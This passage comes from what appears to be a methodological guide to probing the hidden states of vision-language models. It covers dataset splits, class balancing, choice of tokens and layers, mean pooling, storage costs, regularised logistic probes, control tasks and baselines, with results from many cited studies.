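The object is 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres from the camera, except that the pedestrian at the side of the road is never placed at 5 metres, where they would be out of view. Each class has 500 images per distance. The researchers used six models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, two of which are versions of the same model. They trained separate probes for each distance at every layer of the vision encoder, at the projector's output and at every layer of the language model.

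A probe needs one vector per image, so they averaged the hidden states of all patches. This discards position, which matters for telling left from right. For the concepts of position and orientation, they therefore also averaged the left and right halves of the image separately and joined the two results. In the language model, they added the last token's hidden state. They report chance-corrected accuracy,

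(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 90% on a two-way question becomes 80%.

For objects up to 20 metres away, the probes detected presence almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoder onwards. They did worse at greater distances; at 30 metres, a pedestrian takes up only 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. The probes were also worse at recovering counts, but improved in the middle layers of the language model. In Ovis2.5, for example, the score for pedestrians at 10 metres rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16.

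Probe accuracy on the truck's blinkers depended on how the patches were averaged. In the vision encoder, probes stayed close to chance when all patches were averaged together, but reached about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL at 5 metres when the two halves were kept separate. The encoder therefore preserved where the light was. In the middle layers of the language model, accuracy rose from roughly 10% to 90% at short distances even without separate halves. Accuracy on a pedestrian's walking direction stayed poor throughout the language model, although the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL contained some information about it at 5 metres.

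To compare the probes with the models' answers, the researchers trained new probes on only the last token at the final layer. They call a wrong answer a "perceptual failure" if the probe cannot detect the concept either, and a "cognitive failure" if it can. For example, InternVL3.5 was close to chance on the blinkers at 5 metres, while the probe was close to perfect.

Probing the final layer makes the first diagnosis stronger than usual, because only one linear step remains before the output. Information that no linear rule can extract there cannot help the model answer. The term "cognitive failure" is more doubtful because, as in the medical study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not, which may explain part of the gap.

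The 5-metre probes, which were trained in a simulator, were also tested on real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The probes for a pedestrian's presence were right on 82 to 98% of 168 photographs, depending on the model, and the probes for counts were right on 62 to 90% of 52 photographs. The presence results are good evidence that those probes did not rely on features peculiar to the simulator. There is no such test for position or orientation.

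### Shortcuts that pairs leave open

Paired examples control only for what both examples share. Zhang and colleagues collected 198 photographs and gave each one a harmless and a harmful request, so a probe could not predict the label from the photograph alone but could still predict it from the wording. When they replaced every photograph with plain grey, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.96, slightly better than the 0.94 of a probe that had both photograph and request.

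They then varied both the picture and the request. Each group of four items combines two scenes with two requests, for example fresh or spoiled food with a request to describe it or to serve it. Only serving the spoiled food is unsafe. A rule based on the picture alone gives "describe the spoiled food" and "serve the spoiled food" the same score, so it can rank the unsafe item first in only half of the groups. A rule based on the request alone has the same problem. Probes on two models ranked the unsafe item first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups, more than either the picture or the request alone could explain.

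Zhang and colleagues showed that a probe can still succeed on this design when the model never combines the image and the text. They ran each through the model separately and joined the two hidden states. Probes on these vectors still ranked the unsafe item first in 93.0% and 85.9% of groups. A probe can do this by adding a score for "spoiled" to a score for "serve", because the sum is highest for the unsafe item.

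Yes-or-no questions allow a stricter design. Take two photographs, one of a red light and one of a green light, and two questions:

| | Is the light red? | Is the light green? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a red light | yes | no |
| Photograph of a green light | no | yes |

With two photographs and two questions, each photograph and each question has one "yes" and one "no", so neither alone predicts the answer. Adding an image score to a question score can get at most three of the four cases right. A linear probe that predicts all four correctly must therefore be using something that the model computed from the image and the question together.

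### Keeping related items together

VQA v2 has about five questions per photograph. If a researcher randomly assigns each question, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of test, the probability that a test question shares its photograph with at least one training question is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%. If the image comes before the question in the prompt, the image tokens' hidden states are the same for all five questions, so a probe on those tokens would be tested on vectors it had already trained on.

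Photographs are not the only thing that items share. Generated questions reuse a few templates, and the same kinds of object, people or places recur. Here is a tiny dataset for a probe that predicts an object's colour:

| Item | Photograph | Question | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | What colour is the bus? | red |
| 2 | P1 | Is the bus red? | red |
| 3 | P2 | What colour is the bus? | white |
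| 4 | P2 | Is the bus red? | white |
| 5 | P3 | What colour is the mug? | red |
| 6 | P3 | Is the mug red? | red |
| 7 | P4 | What colour is the mug? | white |
| 8 | P4 | Is the mug red? | white |

The claim that a high score supports depends on which items the researcher holds out. (A real study would of course need many more of each.)

| Split | Possible test items | What a high score supports |
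|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 and 7 | The probe can give the colour of objects in photographs it trained on |
| By image | 3, 4, 7 and 8 | It can read the colour of buses and mugs in new photographs |
| By template | 2, 4, 6 and 8 | It still works when the question has a different wording, in the same photographs |
| By entity | 5, 6, 7 and 8 | It can read colour on a kind of object that was not in the training data |

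Splitting by template alone leaves every photograph in both the training and test sets. To claim that the probe handles new photographs and new wording at once, the researcher could train on items 1 and 5 and test on items 4 and 8, but a split this strict discards the other four items, half the data.

The effect of the split varies widely between datasets. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained classifiers to answer benchmark questions from text features and answer statistics, without the images. On VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor scenes, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when they kept all questions about a scene on the same side of the split. On CV-Bench, switching from random to image-based splits made almost no difference (56.1% and 55.7%). In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of text-only models, keeping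 all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Measuring the effect on a new dataset requires running both splits.

Leakage usually raises the score, but it can lower it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set. The probe tended to give the test item the other member's label, which was always wrong, and accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56%. The same can happen with counterfactual images. Two studies of VLMs avoid this by keeping each pair in the same split. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) probes spatial relations on 710 controlled images, and *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) compares original and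 altered views of an image.

Questions about the same entity also need to stay on one side of the split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses several questions about each of a set of scientists. Its main results come from a split that keeps each person on one side, because questions about the same person share facts and vocabulary. For images, the entity might be a kind of object, a patient in a medical dataset or a street. The driving study splits by simulated town, using eight towns for training, one for validation and one for testing in most categories. This prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising streets, but the test set has 50 images for each combination of class and distance, all from a single town that may be easier or harder than others.

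One can also hold out categories or combinations from training. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) trained a probe to predict whether a caption matches its image, then tested it on object classes absent from its training data. In the middle layers, the probe did about as well on these as on familiar classes, with a small drop towards the final layers. This suggests that it had learned something general about agreement between captions and images. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) probed for the coordinates of points in charts. Every horizontal and vertical position occurred in training, but 16 combinations of the two occurred only in the test, so the probe could not succeed by memorising whole positions.

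To group related items, Zhang and colleagues identify photographs by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. This finds exact copies even under different file names, but it misses resized or cropped copies. Finding those requires a measure of visual similarity.

Related test items also make the result less certain. A thousand questions about 50 photographs carry less information than a thousand questions each about a different photograph, because one hard-to-read photograph will cause several errors. A confidence interval that treats the questions as independent is then usually too narrow. Yen addresses this by resampling whole entities instead of single items when computing intervals.

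### Balancing the classes within each question type

A dataset can be balanced overall and still let a probe predict most answers from the question type alone. Suppose it has 500 questions about whether an object is present, 400 of them with the answer "yes", and 500 about whether one object is left of another, 100 of them with the answer "yes". Half of all the answers are "yes", but a probe that detects only the question type can score 80% by predicting "yes" for the first type and "no" for the second. The last token's hidden state carries information about the question, so it almost certainly reveals the type.

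Real benchmarks have skews like this at several levels. Brown and colleagues report that over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions where they appear, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 questions where they appear. Balancing the answers within the question type would not fix the CV-Bench skew, because a model could still guess the answer from the object's name. One would have to balance the answers for each object as well.

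Pooling several datasets creates the same problem. *HALP* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a VLM will hallucinate, or state something the image does not support. Its 10,000 items come from six benchmarks, with 3,926 from the largest and 558 from the smallest. If a model hallucinated on 10% of the items in one benchmark and 60% in another, a probe could do fairly well just by recognising the benchmark. Reporting the score separately for each benchmark would show whether the probe can also predict which items within a benchmark lead to hallucination.

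The simplest way to balance is to discard questions from the larger class. In the example above, keeping 100 "yes" and 100 "no" questions of each type leaves 400 of the 1,000 questions. Discarding questions can also change what the dataset measures. When Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench to make its answers less predictable, they lost 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Alternatively, one can keep all the questions and compare the probe with a rule that always gives the most common answer for the question's type. In the example, that rule would score 80%.

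Researchers need to balance the classes after grouping the items, or at least keep the groups intact while balancing. Removing single items from counterfactual pairs to even out the classes brings back the background differences that the pairing had removed. Discarding whole pairs avoids this, and each complete pair already contributes one item to each class.

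## Choosing where in the model to read

After choosing the label and the data, the researcher chooses which hidden states to give the probe. This choice limits what the probe can find, because each position in a VLM can hold only information that has reached it. The table lists the possible reading points in the order most VLMs process a picture and a question about it.

| Reading point | What can have reached it | What a probe there can test |
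|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | the whole picture, no text | whether the encoder picks up a property of the picture |
| Projector output | the same | whether the property is readable in the form the language model receives |
| Image tokens in the language model | the picture and any text before it | in which layers and at which places in the picture the property is readable |
| Question tokens | the picture and the question up to that word | whether the model has connected the question's words with the picture |
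| Last token | the picture and the whole prompt | what is readable just before the model answers |
| Generated tokens | the prompt and the answer so far | how the readable information changes as the model writes |

In a typical vision encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch. The vector for a patch of road can therefore contain information about the traffic light above it, so a probe that detects the light from that vector doesn't show that the patch itself depicts the light.

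Image tokens change from layer to layer inside the language model. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the model's final output step to image tokens at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. At the best layer for each photograph in LLaVA-1.5, an average of 23.7% of the tokens covering a large object had the object's name as their top word. That layer was on average number 26 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%. A trained probe can often read more than the logit lens because it does not depend on the model's vocabulary.

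In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is usually the end of a short marker that opens the assistant's turn, not the last word of the question. The hidden state at this token produces the first token of the answer, and the hidden state at that first answer token produces the second. "First generated token" can refer to either position, so a study should specify which one it read.

Probing generated tokens is useful for long answers, for example to check each object as the model mentions it. It is a poor way to look for early signs of the answer, because once the model has written "green", the word is part of its input and a probe for the model's answer can read it back.

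### Image tokens cannot depend on a later question

When the image comes before the question, the causal mask keeps the image tokens' hidden states the same for every question. If a photograph shows a red bus and a white van, a probe that reads only these states must give the same answer to "What colour is the bus?" and "What colour is the van?", so it will get at least one wrong.

A probe on image tokens tests what the model extracted from the picture, not whether it found the part that the question asks about. The label must make sense without the question, such as "colour of the bus" for every photograph in the dataset. The researcher needs to extract the image tokens' hidden states only once per image, however many questions go with it.

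In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask several questions about one image. Additional questions leave the image tokens unchanged, so any effect of one question on a later one must pass through the text tokens. When they blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image, accuracy on later questions fell in all 14 models they tested, by 1.77 percentage points overall. The tokens of a later question can therefore carry visual information that the model collected for an earlier one, so it is safer to probe with one question per prompt.

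There are several exceptions to the rule that image tokens are independent of the question:

- **Text before the image.** This includes system prompts and earlier turns of a conversation, so the question in the first turn can affect an image in the second.
- **Two-way attention.** Gemma 3 lets the tokens of an image attend to each other in both directions, which does not let a later question in. PaliGemma also lets image tokens attend to the prompt, so there they do depend on the question.
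- **Cross-attention.** Llama 3.2 Vision has no image tokens in the language model's sequence. Its text tokens take information from the vision encoder's output through separate attention layers, so a probe has to read either the encoder or the text tokens.
- **Question-aware encoders.** InstructBLIP gives the question to the component that extracts features from the image, so the features can already differ between questions before they reach the language model.

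One can check whether the question affects the image tokens in a particular model by running the same image with two different questions of the same length and comparing the image tokens' hidden states at every layer. If the hidden states differ by more than rounding error, the question affects them.

### How image information reaches the answer

Question tokens are a natural place to probe if the model collects visual information there before producing an answer, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

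Neo and colleagues tested the direct route in LLaVA-1.5 with 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?". They blocked the last token from attending to the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours. Doing this in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, but doing it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its original level. They concluded that the last token gets information about the object directly from the image tokens in the middle to late layers. But performance was still at 67% when they blocked this route in all layers, so some of the information must have arrived another way.

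Kaduri and colleagues emphasise the route through the prompt's text because their model could still partly describe photographs when the generated words could not attend to the image. It scored 0.4, about half the practical maximum. That maximum was about 0.8 because the language model that compared the descriptions did not always match objects correctly. When the prompt could not attend to the image, the model scored 0. This result is harder to interpret because the model stopped producing meaningful descriptions, and the intervention may have disrupted more than the flow of visual information.

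Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, looked at which text tokens receive the information. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph, using 200 photographs that each model got right. Each layer has many attention heads, which perform attention in parallel, and switching off a single head's access to the image rarely changed much. Kim and colleagues therefore switched off many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear regression,

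predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + b,

where xᵢ is 1 if head i can access the image and 0 if it cannot. The score is the rescaled logit of the correct answer, and θᵢ estimates how much head i contributes to it.

Kim and colleagues then kept only the most important attention heads and blocked one text token at a time from receiving image information. Blocking the question's words made little difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting image information reach only three tokens in the marker that opens the assistant's turn, including the last token, preserved 97.7% of the score. They infer that the question's meaning first moves to these positions, which then collect the matching information from the image.

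This may be compatible with the result of Kaduri and colleagues, who divide the sequence into image, query and generated tokens. Their query group appears to include the marker, so the marker could have carried much of the information that they attribute to the query. Kim and colleagues also used just one task. Its question, "What is the main object in the image?", contains no word that the model would need to match to a particular part of the picture.

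Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared three tasks: recognition (naming an object), relations (saying where one object is relative to another) and localisation (saying where an object is in the picture). They used drawn shapes and photographs, and selected pairs of images for which Qwen3-VL-4B correctly gave different answers to the same question. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the hidden states of the question tokens with those from the second. If the answer changed to fit the second image, the model was relying on visual information in the question tokens.

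They also blocked attention, as the earlier studies had done. The table compares the two kinds of experiment.

| Task | Images | Answers that followed the replaced question tokens (%) | Accuracy change when the last token cannot attend to the image (points) | Accuracy change when question tokens cannot attend to the image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
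| Recognition | photographs | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations | shapes | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations | photographs | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation | shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | photographs | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For recognition, replacing the hidden states of the question tokens hardly ever changed the answer, which suggests that the model normally uses the direct route. Yet blocking that route did not hurt performance, apparently because the model can switch to the text tokens. This explains much of the disagreement, because blocking attention shows whether the model needs a route, while replacing hidden states shows whether it normally uses that route.

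Salazar and colleagues also measured when the information moves, by replacing the hidden states at one layer at a time. Their score is

restoration = (P_patched − P_first) / (P_second − P_first),

where each P is the probability of the second image's answer: after the replacement, with the first image alone, and with the second image alone. If these are 0.47, 0.02 and 0.92, restoration is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. For relations, the image tokens mattered in the early layers and the question tokens took over in the intermediate ones. For recognition, the question tokens had no effect at any layer.

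A probe for the relation between two objects should therefore include the question tokens from the middle layers onwards. This fits the diagram study by Yoshida and colleagues, in which probes could read the arrow between two named nodes from the question tokens. For an object's identity, the image tokens and the last token are better choices if the aim is to follow the route the model normally uses.

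When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, recognition relied more on the text tokens, although accuracy barely changed. A multiple-choice version of a question may therefore need a different reading point than an open-ended one.

The question tokens can also contain information that the model doesn't normally use. When Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the text tokens' hidden states from a run on a real photograph, it still chose the correct object name 81.9% of the time. A probe on those tokens could presumably read the object's identity, even though the model usually gets it from the image tokens.

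These experiments have two main gaps. Salazar and colleagues used only pairs that the model answered correctly, so the routes may differ when it makes a mistake. They also left special tokens, such as the turn markers, out of their text group. When they blocked the other routes, information may therefore still have passed through the tokens that mattered most in Kim and colleagues' results.

### When an entity becomes readable

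The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of token. To answer "In which country is this glacier?", a VLM has to recognise the glacier and then recall the country. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Late to Recall* that some VLMs finish the first step too late. Language models recall facts about a named entity partly in their early layers. If a VLM recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, the early layers have already run and can't help it recall the country.

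Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 VLMs on questions about pictures whose main entity the VLM could name. For comparison, they gave the entity's name to the language model that each VLM was built on. Eleven VLMs recalled fewer facts from the picture than their language model did from the name. For five of the models, they also trained probes to predict the entity.

| Model | Language model, given the name (%) | VLM, given the picture (%) | Layers in which probes read the entity well |
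|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | middle to late |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | middle to late |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | middle to late |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | all |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | all |

Venhoff and colleagues ran their probing experiment on 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. GPT-4.1 received each photograph's class name and wrote a factual question about it. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the question tokens and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the class. The training set was 20% of the data, or about ten photographs per class.

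The wording of the question may reveal part of the answer. If the question is where "this breed" originated, for example, the class is probably an animal. Venhoff and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the high accuracy in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL comes from the picture. But the wording is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with the LLaVA models. If simple word cues were enough, probes on the early layers of those models should have done well too, and they did poorly.

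The probes also measure only when the entity becomes readable in the question tokens. The image tokens of the LLaVA models may contain it much earlier. Object recognition can bypass the question tokens, so the entity may appear late in this experiment partly because of which tokens were probed.

A separate experiment supports the explanation more directly. For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that the VLM got wrong and its language model got right. They copied outputs from the language model's early layers into the VLM, which corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. (The 35% comes from the best of several layer ranges, so it is somewhat flattering.)

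### What survives from hidden states to output scores

The last token's hidden state has thousands of entries, but a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much other information about the image remains between that hidden state and the answer. They showed three VLMs CLEVR scenes, some with added noise or blur, and asked whether a described object, such as a yellow sphere, was present.

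They then trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states and on two more compact sources: the model's final scores for its highest-scoring words, and scores from the tuned lens, which is trained to convert each layer's hidden state into provisional output scores. The tuned lens let them follow the scores for "yes" and "no" through all the layers. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B on scenes that contained the object.

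| Property | Chance | Best hidden state | "Yes" and "no" scores through all layers | Final scores, top 2 words | Final scores, top 30 to 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object | 12 | 83 | 65 | 16 | 84 |
| Material of the object | 50 | 83 | 73 | 52 | 62 |
| Size of the object | 50 | 89 | 84 | 59 | 76 |
| Position in a 3 × 3 grid | 11 | 32 | 20 | 11 | 15 |
| Colours of the other objects | 50 | 69 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
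| Materials of the other objects | 50 | 58 | 54 | 50 | 50 |

Probes predicted the object's colour as accurately from the model's final scores for a few dozen words as from the best hidden state. Some of this accuracy comes from the question, which often names the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the probes were still above chance for properties the question did not mention, but less accurate than for those it did.

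At the last token, even the best layer gave only 58% for the materials of the other objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues call the hidden states an "oracle" that encodes every aspect of the scene, which is too strong for that token. The image tokens are a better place to read for a researcher interested in the background.

With about 500 output scores, accuracy on colour fell back to 12%. The larger set includes the smaller one, so it contains at least as much information. The probe must have failed to learn from the additional scores, probably because it overfitted.

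These results suggest a limited way to probe closed models. Some interfaces return scores for the most probable words, and an outsider could train a probe on those without access to hidden states. But Fedzechkina and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and their probes worked best with roughly 30 to 80 scores, which may be more than an interface provides.

### What averaging over patches destroys

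A probe needs an input of fixed size, but in many models the number of image tokens varies between pictures. Researchers often solve this by averaging all image tokens into one vector, a method called mean pooling.

Averaging over image tokens can dilute a small object's signal until a probe no longer detects it. In the photographs that Neo and colleagues used, the object covered about 13 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens. If its presence changes each of those tokens by 1 unit, the average changes by 13/576, or about 0.02 units. Differences in the background can easily hide such a small change.

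Averaging can also destroy the link between properties. Suppose, as a simplification, that each token's vector is the sum of one part for colour and one for the kind of object. A red bus and a white van then give the average

½ (red + bus) + ½ (white + van),

which is the same as the average for a white bus and a red van. A probe on this vector could detect that something is red, but not which vehicle it is. Position disappears in the same way unless the tokens themselves encode it.

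If the dataset gives the object's position, one can average only the tokens that cover it. In Qwen3-VL, each image token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an object spanning pixels 320 to 384 horizontally and 96 to 192 vertically falls on six tokens, in columns 10 and 11 and rows 3 to 5, counting from zero. Many models crop or resize the picture first, so the object's coordinates need the same transformation.

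The tokens surrounding an object are worth including too. Neo and colleagues replaced selected image tokens with an average vector and counted how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong. Replacing only the object's tokens made 33% of the answers wrong. Also replacing their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens in total, raised this to 87%. Replacing 40 random tokens made none of the answers wrong.

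A probe that reads only the object's tokens can still miss information the model uses. Kim and colleagues found that LLaVA named the main object using only some of the tokens on it, plus a few background tokens. Training a separate probe at each patch position avoids averaging, but having many more probes makes it more likely that one scores well by chance.

### Storing and extracting the hidden states

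Reading every position at every layer quickly takes up a lot of storage. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. At 2 bytes per number, the image tokens of one picture need

576 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 150,994,944 bytes,

or about 151 MB. The last token needs 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB.

| What to store | One image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
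| All image tokens, all layers | 151 MB | 1.5 TB |
| All image tokens, one layer | 4.7 MB | 47 GB |
| 33 tokens around an object, all layers | 8.7 MB | 87 GB |
| Average of the image tokens, all layers | 0.26 MB | 2.6 GB |
| Last token, all layers | 0.26 MB | 2.6 GB |

The last token's hidden state depends on the question, so it has to be stored for each question, not just for each image. A reasonable compromise is to store the averaged image tokens and the last token for the whole dataset, and to keep all image tokens only for a few layers or a small sample. Individual positions can't be recovered from an average, so anyone who might need them later should save them from the start.

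For some models, a standard library returns the hidden states directly. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* introduces VLM-Lens, a toolkit that covers a wider range, with 16 base models and more than 30 variants. The user writes a short configuration file that names the model, the image folder, the prompt and the layers to record. VLM-Lens then attaches a forward hook to each chosen layer. The hook is a function that copies the layer's output each time the layer runs. VLM-Lens can also list a model's layers, and it provides a separate software environment for each model because different VLMs often need conflicting versions of the same libraries.

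The results go into an SQLite database, with one entry per recorded output. Each entry contains the model, image path, prompt, label, layer and output values. It does not mark which positions hold image tokens, question tokens or the last token, so the researcher has to work this out from the model's prompt format.

The toolkit's own probing demonstration avoids choosing which tokens to read by averaging over all input tokens, including the question. This is convenient for comparing models, but a high score for predicting the object's colour doesn't show whether the probe could read the colour from the image tokens or only from the text that followed them.

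## Training the probe and checking that it has not memorised the data

Once the hidden states are stored, training a probe is an ordinary classification problem in which each item is a row of numbers with a label. The difficulty is that a study may have 4,096 numbers per item but only a few hundred items. When a two-way problem has fewer training items than numbers per item, a linear probe can almost always get every training label right, even if the labels are random. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, and measuring test accuracy also requires some precautions.

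### The standard procedure

1. Split the items into training, validation and test sets, keeping related items together.
2. Standardise each entry of the hidden state: subtract its mean over the training items and divide by its standard deviation over the training items. Use the same two numbers for the validation and test items.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, trying several penalty strengths.
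4. Keep the version that does best on the validation items.
5. Score that version on the test items, once.

Logistic regression is the linear probe described earlier, trained with a softmax. With the penalty, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log qᵢ + (λ/2) Σ w²,

where qᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of item i, the second sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger λ keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to bend itself around individual training items. (The scikit-learn library uses a setting called C instead, which works the other way round: a small C means a strong penalty.)

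One reason to standardise is that the penalty treats all entries alike, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) points out. Without standardising, a few entries with high variance can dominate the probe. Suppose two entries are equally informative, but one has a standard deviation of 100 and the other of 1. The second needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same effect, and its penalty is 10,000 times as large, so the probe will make little use of it. Another reason is that, in *Cosine Misleads*, the size of the unstandardised hidden states dominated the optimiser's steps, and probe accuracy partly reflected that size.

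Researchers usually try penalty values that differ by factors of ten. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes text-only models, tries five values from 0.01 to 100 and uses the stronger penalty when two perform equally well on the validation items.

### When a small neural network is justified

A linear probe is the sensible default, but a small neural network is also worth trying when the linear probe fails on a property that the model evidently uses, such as the colour of the arrow in the diagrams of Yoshida and colleagues. Another good reason to try one is to support a claim that some information is absent, which is more convincing if a more powerful classifier also fails to find it.

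If the network succeeds, the hidden state contains the information needed to answer, but the network may have computed part of the answer itself. In the earlier example with two traffic lights and two questions, a linear probe cannot get all four answers right if the hidden state records only the colour in the picture and the colour in the question. A network with a few hidden units can, by checking whether the two colours match. Its success would show that the hidden state contains both colours, but not that the VLM compared them.

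A neural network also has many more weights to memorise with. The probes in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* have one hidden layer of 512 units. With hidden states of 4,096 entries and eight classes, such a probe has about 2.1 million weights, while a linear probe has about 33,000.

It is worth training both a linear and a nonlinear probe and comparing them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* did this with features from a vision encoder, and its nonlinear classifier beat the linear one by at most 2 percentage points on any part of the data. When the difference is that small, there is little reason to report the nonlinear probe.

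### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising by giving probes a task that they can only solve by memorising. The probes were trained on representations from ELMo, a text model. The standard task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 options. The control task instead gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so if "dog" was labelled a verb, it was a verb in every training and test sentence.

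They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
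| A much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the neural network score almost the same on the real task. The control shows that the network could have got most of its score by memorising a tag for each word, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help here. Using fewer hidden units, training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights did help, although Hewitt and Liang had to search for settings that worked.

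They also tried a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on it and the simpler probe 89.0%, so some of the information may have required a nonlinear probe. But the network scored 93.0% on the control, higher than on the real task.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) argue in *Probing via Prompting* that control accuracy depends on the hidden states a probe reads as well as on the probe itself. They ran a similar control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, where accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network. Presumably words are harder to tell apart from the random model's hidden states, and a probe has to identify a word before it can look up a memorised tag.

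Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states, but less straightforward to use for comparing layers or models. Hewitt and Liang compared layers with this dependence in mind. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, with selectivity of 26.0 and 31.4 respectively. They suggest that the first layer scored slightly higher because word identity is easier to read there.

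### What shuffled labels can and cannot detect

Studies of VLMs usually run a simpler control that gives every item its own random label. In the control task, the same words appeared in training and testing, so memorising their tags helped ELMo's probe. Memorising random labels for training photographs doesn't help a probe label new ones, so it should score at chance on them however much it can memorise.

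*To See or To Please* (2026) took 1,000 hidden states from each of three VLMs and randomly gave half of them one label and half the other. Probes trained on these labels had held-out accuracy close to 50%, with no layer of any model exceeding 53%. On the same kind of hidden states, a probe trained to detect whether the model had received the real image or none reached at least 99%. The random-label control makes it unlikely that this high accuracy comes from an error such as testing on training items. The control does not measure the probe's capacity, since a far larger probe should also have scored about 50%. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also reports low accuracy on shuffled labels.

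With such labels, one can detect memorisation only from training accuracy. Another option is to follow Hewitt and Liang and assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the kind of object. For a colour probe, every bus could be labelled "green" and every mug "red", whatever their colours in the photographs. If the probe does well on new photographs of buses and mugs, it can recognise the kind of object and look up its assigned colour, and it might be doing the same with the true labels.

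Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe is memorising, but not whether it gets its answers from the question alone. For example, if the answer is "red" for 85% of questions about fire engines and "yellow" for 85% of questions about taxis, a probe that reads only the question can score 85%. Shuffling breaks the link between the words and the labels, so the accuracy of the shuffled control falls to 50%. The 35-point difference looks like strong evidence of visual information, even though the probe never used the images.

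*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* treats a probe's significantly better performance on real labels than on shuffled ones as a sign that the VLM encodes task-relevant information. But its probes also read the question tokens, so that information may come from the question's wording alone. Ruling this out requires a text-only baseline or a residualised probe, which first removes what the text predicts.

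### The untrained-model baseline

In another control, the researcher keeps the labels but gives the model's layers random weights, then extracts hidden states for the same items and trains the same probe on them. If the probe does as well as it did on the trained model, training the model did not make the label easier to read from the hidden states.

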